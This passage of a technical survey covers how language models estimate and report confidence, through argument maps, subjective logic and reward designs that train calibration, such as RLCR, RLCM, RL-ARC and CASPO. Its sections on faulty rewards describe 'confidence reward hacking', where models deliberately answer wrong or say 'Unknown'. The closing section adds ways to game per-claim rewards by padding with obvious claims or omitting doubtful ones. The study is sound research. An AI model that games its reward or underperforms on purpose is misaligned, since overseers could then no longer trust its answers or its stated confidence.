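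The original system avoids this between arguments on the same side by writing only one per side, but systems that collect more arguments need some protection. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has several models discuss a question and discards arguments whose text is too similar to what the map already contains. But similar text is an imperfect sign of shared evidence. "The neighbor blames the heater" looks like a new argument even if the neighbor only knows about the bills. Two meter readings from different weeks might look like duplicates even though the second adds information.

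Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, define independence by the evidence itself. Two opinions are independent only if the sources behind them do not overlap. They use subjective logic, an existing system for calculating with uncertain opinions. In it, each opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, these are usually:

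belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Six favorable observations give a belief of 0.75. If a second source has six different favorable observations, the rule for independent evidence adds the two sets, and belief rises to 12/14, or 0.86. If the second source has the same six observations, the rule for dependent evidence averages the two opinions, and belief stays at 0.75.

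This notation also distinguishes a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, which DF-QuAD cannot do. One observation for and one against leave an uncertainty of 0.50, while twenty for and twenty against leave only 0.05. A support link needs two opinions about the conclusion, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. When there is no uncertainty, combining them is the same calculation that gave the household's conclusion a probability of 0.66. Herd and colleagues apply the rules of subjective logic to engineers' safety arguments, not to reasoning by language models. Someone still has to work out which sources overlap, which is the difficult part in the neighbor's case.

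In a Confidence Reasoning Graph, ten sub-claims with a confidence of 0.95 each multiply to 0.60. As the first section showed, this is correct if each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true. But the model scores each end claim separately, without that assumption, so the true figure could be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. If all ten claims concern fields in one record, and the only real risk is that the agent never saved it, then the claims are either all true or all false, so confidence in the whole task should be 0.95.

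King and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a remedy, scoring each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. In the example with the record, the first claim would then get 0.95 and the others nearly 1. They did not use this method because it needs more complicated questions and because errors in the answers could make the result depend on the order of the claims.

Three language models judged 300 graphs for obvious overlap between claims. Depending on the judge and the set of graphs, they found that 77% to 97% of the sampled pairs of neighboring claims neither implied nor contradicted each other. This does not establish independence, since the claims about the unsaved record would pass too. Necessity was a bigger problem. On the office workflows, the judges considered only 42% to 64% of the sub-claims in Qwen's graphs necessary for the claim above them. An unnecessary sub-claim lowers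 the product even if the task can succeed without it.

Qwen's estimates were well calibrated despite these faults. GPT-5.6 Sol drew graphs that met the method's requirements better, but its confidence on the office workflows averaged only 0.15, while 39% of the runs succeeded. Qwen's average matched the success rate. Two errors may have cancelled out for Qwen, because its scores for single claims were too high, while multiplying them counted the same doubt more than once and lowered the result. If so, the calibration might not hold with a different model or graphs of a different size.

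### What the map reveals about the reasoning

Freedman and colleagues call their trained system's verdicts faithful "by construction" because software calculates each verdict from the arguments and their scores. This is a stronger guarantee than a chain of thought offers.

The guarantee makes it possible to identify exactly which arguments determined the result. Jin and colleagues remove one link at a time and recalculate. In the example with a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.4, the heater claim's strength is 0.7. It falls to 0.3 without the supporter and rises to 0.9 without the attacker, so the supporter has twice the effect. Removing one link at a time can be misleading when arguments overlap. If two supporters at 0.6 restate the same evidence, removing one lowers the claim's strength only from 0.92 to 0.80, but removing both lowers it to 0.50.

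However, the guarantee covers only the calculation. The map does not show why the model gave an argument a score of 0.8 rather than 0.3. A model already biased toward blaming the heater could give high scores to every argument that agreed, and the verdict would still follow correctly from the map. The arguments may also come from what the model learned in training rather than from a document. *ArgLLM-App* lets users upload documents for the model to draw on, so they can check its arguments against a source.

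Another model draws a Confidence Reasoning Graph after the run, using only the agent's visible text and actions. The graph is not meant to show how the agent reasoned. If the agent guessed how to repair the loop and a test then confirmed the guess, the graph will rightly show strong support. That is enough for a user deciding whether to accept the work, but the graph does not show whether the agent knew it was guessing. The estimate also comes too late to stop the agent from building on a bad guess earlier in the run.

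### Errors in drawing the map

Even careful scores don't help much if the links are wrong. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested whether a language model can check argument graphs. They took 112 short texts for which people had drawn the graphs and inserted structural defects into those graphs, such as a missing field or a circle of claims that support one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times and found between 93% and 100% of each kind of defect in all three reviews.

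The model was less reliable on sound graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112 original graphs, and on about 6% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. An ordinary program found every defect without a false alarm and took about a thousandth of a second per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for the model. Bąba and Chudziak recommend using a program for everything a program can decide and a language model only for the rest.

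The rest includes the questions that matter most for confidence, such as whether one claim supports another and how strongly. Bąba and Chudziak point out that systems like the one by Freedman and colleagues never check the base scores or whether a link should be a support or an attack. Their test covered only structural defects in graphs with three to ten nodes, so it doesn't show how often models make these other mistakes. But the reviewer objected more often to graphs with exceptions, which are premises that block an argument, and it sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument it was meant to block.

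Such a mistake can greatly change the result. If the model that draws the household's map marks the refrigerator argument as a supporter of the heater claim, DF-QuAD combines 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.88, and the claim's score rises from 0.7 to 0.94. The program that found every structural defect would accept this map, because a graph with the wrong sign on a link is still structurally valid.

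## Training models to report uncertainty during reasoning

Verifiers and argument graphs calculate confidence outside the model that did the reasoning. Training could instead change the model itself, so that the confidence it reports while reasoning matches how often it is right. The usual training for reasoning models does not do this.

When training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. Saying "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should always guess. The reward is also the same whether the model says it is 30% or 100% sure, so training doesn't correct overconfidence.

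*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But when the trained model had to state its confidence, its Brier score was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50, which are the scores it would get by stating 100% confidence every time.

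### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts the squared gap used in the Brier score:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as:

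average reward = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The model always gets the highest average reward by stating p, the answer's actual chance of being right. That reward is p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to estimate. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

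The table compares RLCR with training on right answers alone. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, RLCR | Gap, answers only | Gap, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 | 21 |
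| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 | 25 |

RLCR greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, but the gap was still more than 20 points on unfamiliar kinds of question. When the model gave several different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence figures for them often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

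The improvement came mainly from the reward and much less from having the model write about its uncertainty. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had a gap of 9 points even without this analysis.

### When a wrong answer earns more

If the squared gap has too much weight in the reward, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong. With a weight of k, a model that states its correct probability p of being right earns p − k × p × (1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. With k = 1, the average reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative. With k = 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 on average, and the model does better by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance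 of being right is below 50%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it happens in practice (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
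|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR (weight 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared gap with weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty in place of the squared gap | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared gap alone, with no reward for right answers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. Some models trained with faulty rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, a weight of 2 reduced accuracy almost to zero, but on another it didn't visibly reduce accuracy, even though the model could solve only a third of the hard problems in that set. A faulty reward therefore creates an incentive that the model doesn't always learn to exploit.

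Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with a proposal by Kalai and colleagues for scoring tests. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3, so a test-taker should answer only if at least 75% sure. Suppose a model that states a confidence of q has to answer at every threshold below q and abstain at every threshold above it. Averaging its scores over all thresholds, with a weight of 2(1 − t), gives:

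right answer: ∫ 2(1 − t) dt from 0 to q = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫ 2t dt from 0 to q = −q²

RLCR uses these rewards, so stating 0.6 is equivalent to accepting every bet worth taking at a 60% probability and declining the rest.

### Confidence figures the model never tries

Even a sound reward can only act on confidence figures that the model outputs during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before this kind of training. If a model can output one of two figures, the expected update towards the better one is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability that the model outputs it. This product is 0.25 when π is 50% and about 0.02 when π is 2%, so learning starts about 13 times more slowly in the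 second case.

As a result, the model may keep using a few high confidence levels and only adjust how often it uses each. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers report that the model's AUROC did not improve during training. In their final mathematics tests, however, it was 0.72 before RLCR and 0.82 after, so the model did get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

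CalibSFT is a round of fine-tuning, done before reinforcement learning, that trains a model to report its confidence in its answers. The model first answers each question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The training data include each target value equally often. The model learns to report confidence from all the answers, but it learns reasoning only from the right ones.

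On mathematics, starting RLCR from this point reduced the gap from 14.5 to 8.6 points and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On other questions, the gap fell from 31.2 to 18.2 points and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Average calibration and AUROC also improved with four other confidence rewards.

Another option is a smoother training target than right or wrong. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each factual question, measured how much they varied in meaning, and converted this into a probability of error. They then trained a model to state that probability for an answer written beforehand. On similar questions, this model's gap was 7.2 points, compared with 15.7 for a model trained with a squared-gap reward. On grade-school mathematics, the gaps were 3.2 and 33.3 points, though the two models ranked their answers about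 equally well. Like UProp's estimate, this target reflects how much the model's answers vary rather than how good its evidence is.

### Rewarding confidence partway through a chain

All of these methods train a single figure for a finished answer. In April 2026, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, introduced RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), which also rewards confidence at points inside the chain. For each chain that the model writes during training, the method works as follows:

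1. Software cuts the chain at several lengths.
2. At each cut, it ends the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately, four times. The share of right answers, Y, estimates the chance of success from that point.
3. A probe reads the model's hidden activations at the cut and turns them into a confidence C. It learns to predict Y.
4. The software calls a cut good if Y is at least 0.5 and bad otherwise. The margin is the average C at the good cuts minus the average C at the bad ones.
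5. The model receives 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a tenth of the margin.

Suppose the values of Y at four cuts are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The margin is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so a right final answer earns 1.03. The margin rewards the model for chains in which the probe's confidence separates good states from bad ones. The probe itself learns only from the values of Y.

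The researchers chose a margin because requiring confidence to match success exactly had forced a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in their tests. The margin depends only on the difference between confidence at good cuts and at bad ones, so 0.9 and 0.6 score the same as 0.4 and 0.1. Only the probe's training keeps the confidences realistic. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success at a cut is 60%, there is an 18% chance that at most one of four attempts will be right and the cut will be labeled bad.

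The next table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, five mathematics sets | Gap, mathematics | Gap, programming | Gap, logic | Gap, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.3% | 10.1 | 18.2 | 33.6 | 17.7 |
| Right answers only | 62.1% | 13.0 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| RLCR | 61.0% | 18.9 | 21.8 | 40.4 | 56.2 |
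| RLCM | 61.8% | 9.1 | 5.1 | 14.5 | 10.2 |

RLCM kept almost all of the accuracy gained from ordinary training without worsening calibration on mathematics. It also had the smallest gap at nearly every length at which the researchers cut off the reasoning. But its advantage over ordinary training was small on logic and science, and its gap was larger on one mathematics set (7.0 points versus 4.5). The comparison with RLCR is not fair, because RLCR's confidence is a number the model writes, while the other methods' confidence comes from probes.

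A better test used the same kind of probe and changed only the reward. On the 2024 AIME problems, the gap was 22.4 points with a squared-gap penalty at the end of the chain, 6.4 with the same penalty at the intermediate cuts, and 6.1 with RLCM's margin. On the 2025 problems, the gaps were 31.7, 17.1 and 12.3 points. So most of the improvement came from supervising the intermediate cuts, and the margin added less.

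RLCM's confidence is in the model's activations and may not appear in its text. On the 2025 problems, the trained model used fewer hedges such as "perhaps" than the starting model or the one trained on right answers alone, although it corrected itself about as often as the starting model. A program that writes memories or summaries from the text would therefore have fewer signs of doubt to work from than before, even though a probe could read that doubt more accurately from the activations.

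### Confidence in the reasoning as a whole

RL-ARC, which Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, introduced in October, has the model write two figures. One is its confidence in the answer, a, and the other is its confidence that the reasoning is correct, r. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a further penalty:

penalty for a right answer = λ₁ × (a − r)²

penalty for a wrong answer = λ₂ × r²

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. If the answer is right, the model loses reward when its confidence in the answer differs from its confidence in the reasoning. If the answer is wrong, it loses reward for confidence in the reasoning.

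This training has no labels for whether the reasoning was correct. The reward scores r only against the final answer, so a sound argument that ends in a wrong answer counts as a bad one. The penalty also lowers the figures that maximize the average reward. If both weights are 0.5 and the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model does best by stating about 0.54 for the answer and 0.32 for the reasoning. This helps counter overconfidence, but neither figure is then the correct probability.

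Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. On mathematics tests, RL-ARC and RLCR were almost equally accurate (66.1% and 66.0%) and had similar gaps (15 and 16 points), but RL-ARC ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.83 versus 0.76. On other kinds of questions, RL-ARC's gap was 17 points and RLCR's was 22. A third method, which combines confidence figures stated throughout the reasoning, did worse on these questions, with a gap of 31 points.

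Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the penalty for wrong answers. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar questions, the gap was 20 points with neither penalty, 21 with only the penalty for right answers and 15 with only the penalty for wrong answers. This fits the downward shift. Lee and Lee also report better calibrated confidence in the reasoning, but they used a language model to judge the reasoning and acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

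### Preferences between steps

CASPO (confidence-aware step-wise preference optimization), which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, published in May, trains single steps. Its measure of confidence is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during the step, with low entropy counting as high confidence. Another model judges whether each step is correct, and the software then builds pairs of a preferred and a rejected step:

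- If a step is correct and confident, the software leaves it out.
- If a step is correct but uncertain, the software prefers it to a likely alternative.
- If a step is wrong, the software prefers the correct version to it.

Training on these pairs makes the preferred steps more probable relative to the rejected ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's average entropy was 0.38 on correct steps and 0.42 on wrong ones, so it was almost equally confident in both. After training, its entropy was 0.22 on correct steps and 0.88 on wrong ones. For the mathematics version of the model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.8% to 76.6%, and the gap fell from 18.4 to 8.1 points. Training on preferences without the confidence rule raised accuracy to only 71.2% and reduced the gap to 14.2 points.

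When the trained model solves a new problem, the software multiplies the step confidences along each line of reasoning and abandons any line whose product falls below a threshold. This raised the average accuracy of another Qwen model on mathematics from 50.6% to 56.1%. The product is not used in training. It has the same form as chain confidence, but the step confidences are calculated from entropy and need not be the probabilities that the steps are right.

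It is unclear what the labels in CASPO measure, because Chen and colleagues first describe the judge as checking each step and later as checking only final answers. Either way, training makes the model more confident in steps that turn out well, even when it had good reason to be unsure. If the household's heater did cause the rise, the pairs would rank that diagnosis above the others, although the only evidence would still be that two events happened in the same month.

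### Chance of success and support for a claim

The targets in these methods can differ from the support for a model's latest claim. Suppose a model concludes from weak evidence that the heater is at fault, but in its next step it always reads the household's meter log and corrects any mistake. The evidence might justify a probability of 0.2 for the claim, while the chance of a right final answer is 0.9. Now suppose the model has read the heater's consumption from a reliable meter but still has to apply a complicated tariff, which it gets wrong 70% of the time. The claim should have a probability near 1, but the chance of a right final answer is 0.3. A model that learned its confidence from the final outcome of each chain would be more confident in the first case than in the second.

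RLCM partly avoids the first problem, because it makes the model answer at once and so does not count later corrections. But this creates a different mismatch, between the target and the support for the model's claims. A model that has correctly read three years of bills but not yet drawn a conclusion may answer poorly if stopped, so its well-supported claims get a low target. If a model already remembers the answer to a problem, every stopping point gets a high target, whatever the earlier steps claim. Wang, Zuo and colleagues state that their target measures whether the model can answer at that point, which is the right quantity for deciding when to stop reasoning.

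The last claim in a chain is the answer itself, so the chance of success is the probability that the claim is true. Here a calibration reward does give the model some reason to account for doubtful premises. In the household example, a model that states the correct probability of a smaller bill, 0.66, receives an average reward of 0.436 under RLCR. If it states 0.9, as if the heater claim were settled, it receives 0.378.

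But the model can earn that reward without following the argument. It might learn that predictions about household bills come true about two thirds of the time and state 0.66 for all of them. It would then be well calibrated on such questions, but its figure would not change if someone measured the heater's consumption. Calibration tests on final answers cannot distinguish this model from one that accounts for the uncertainty in its earlier steps.

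None of RLCR, RLCM, RL-ARC and CASPO trains a model to lower its confidence in a claim when the claims it depends on are uncertain. RLCR and RL-ARC reward the model's confidence figures for the whole attempt, RLCM rewards differences between states, and CASPO treats each step separately. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that comes closer. The model attaches a confidence to every sentence, and each confidence is rewarded according to whether a judge finds the sentence true. Over many sentences with similar evidence, this reward is highest when confidence matches support, but it doesn't take into account which sentences depend on which others.

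Some evidence suggests that models do not learn this dependence by themselves. *LoRU* (2026) compared the uncertainty of 839 pairs of neighboring steps. A step's uncertainty correlated at 0.46 with the previous step's uncertainty when both were scored in context, but at only 0.05 when the previous step was scored on its own. These correlations come from ordinary outputs, so they can't show what caused the later uncertainty. A separate controlled comparison scored the same answer with and without the preceding reasoning, and the model was more confident with the reasoning in 63.7% of chains.

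### Data for training models to carry doubt

To train this directly, researchers would need reasoning chains divided into claims, a record of which claims each one uses, and a correct probability for every claim. The first two are feasible, since prompts like the one in *When the Chain Breaks* already produce links between claims and their premises. But these links only show that a claim depends on a premise. The correct probability also depends on how likely the claim would be if the premise were false.

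The scores from ARES, the method by You and colleagues, could serve as approximate targets. But a model trained on them would learn the rating model's mistakes. The scores can also differ from the correct probabilities because ARES drops a doubtful premise instead of assuming it is false.

Simulated problems would avoid both difficulties. A program could invent thousands of households, choose the real cause of each higher bill at random, and generate evidence of known strength. It could then apply RLCR's squared gap to the model's confidence in every claim, including the last. The problems would have to come in pairs that differ only in the evidence for one premise. Weaker evidence for the heater claim should make the model much less confident in a smaller bill, but should hardly affect that confidence if the supplier has cut its prices. A model that had only learned an average for household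 bills would do badly on such pairs, and so would one that lowered every later confidence figure whenever a premise was in doubt. It is unclear whether the skill would transfer to real problems, because calibration declined so much outside the training domain in the RLCR experiments.

Rewarding every claim would also give models a new way to hack the reward. If each true claim earned a reward, a model could add obvious ones, such as "a heater uses electricity", and collect nearly 1 for each. If the reward only penalized the squared gap, the model could avoid penalties by leaving out its doubtful claims, which later steps and readers most need to see. One way to prevent both is to fix the claims in advance and have the model supply only its confidence in each, as Jenane and colleagues did with their prewritten answers.
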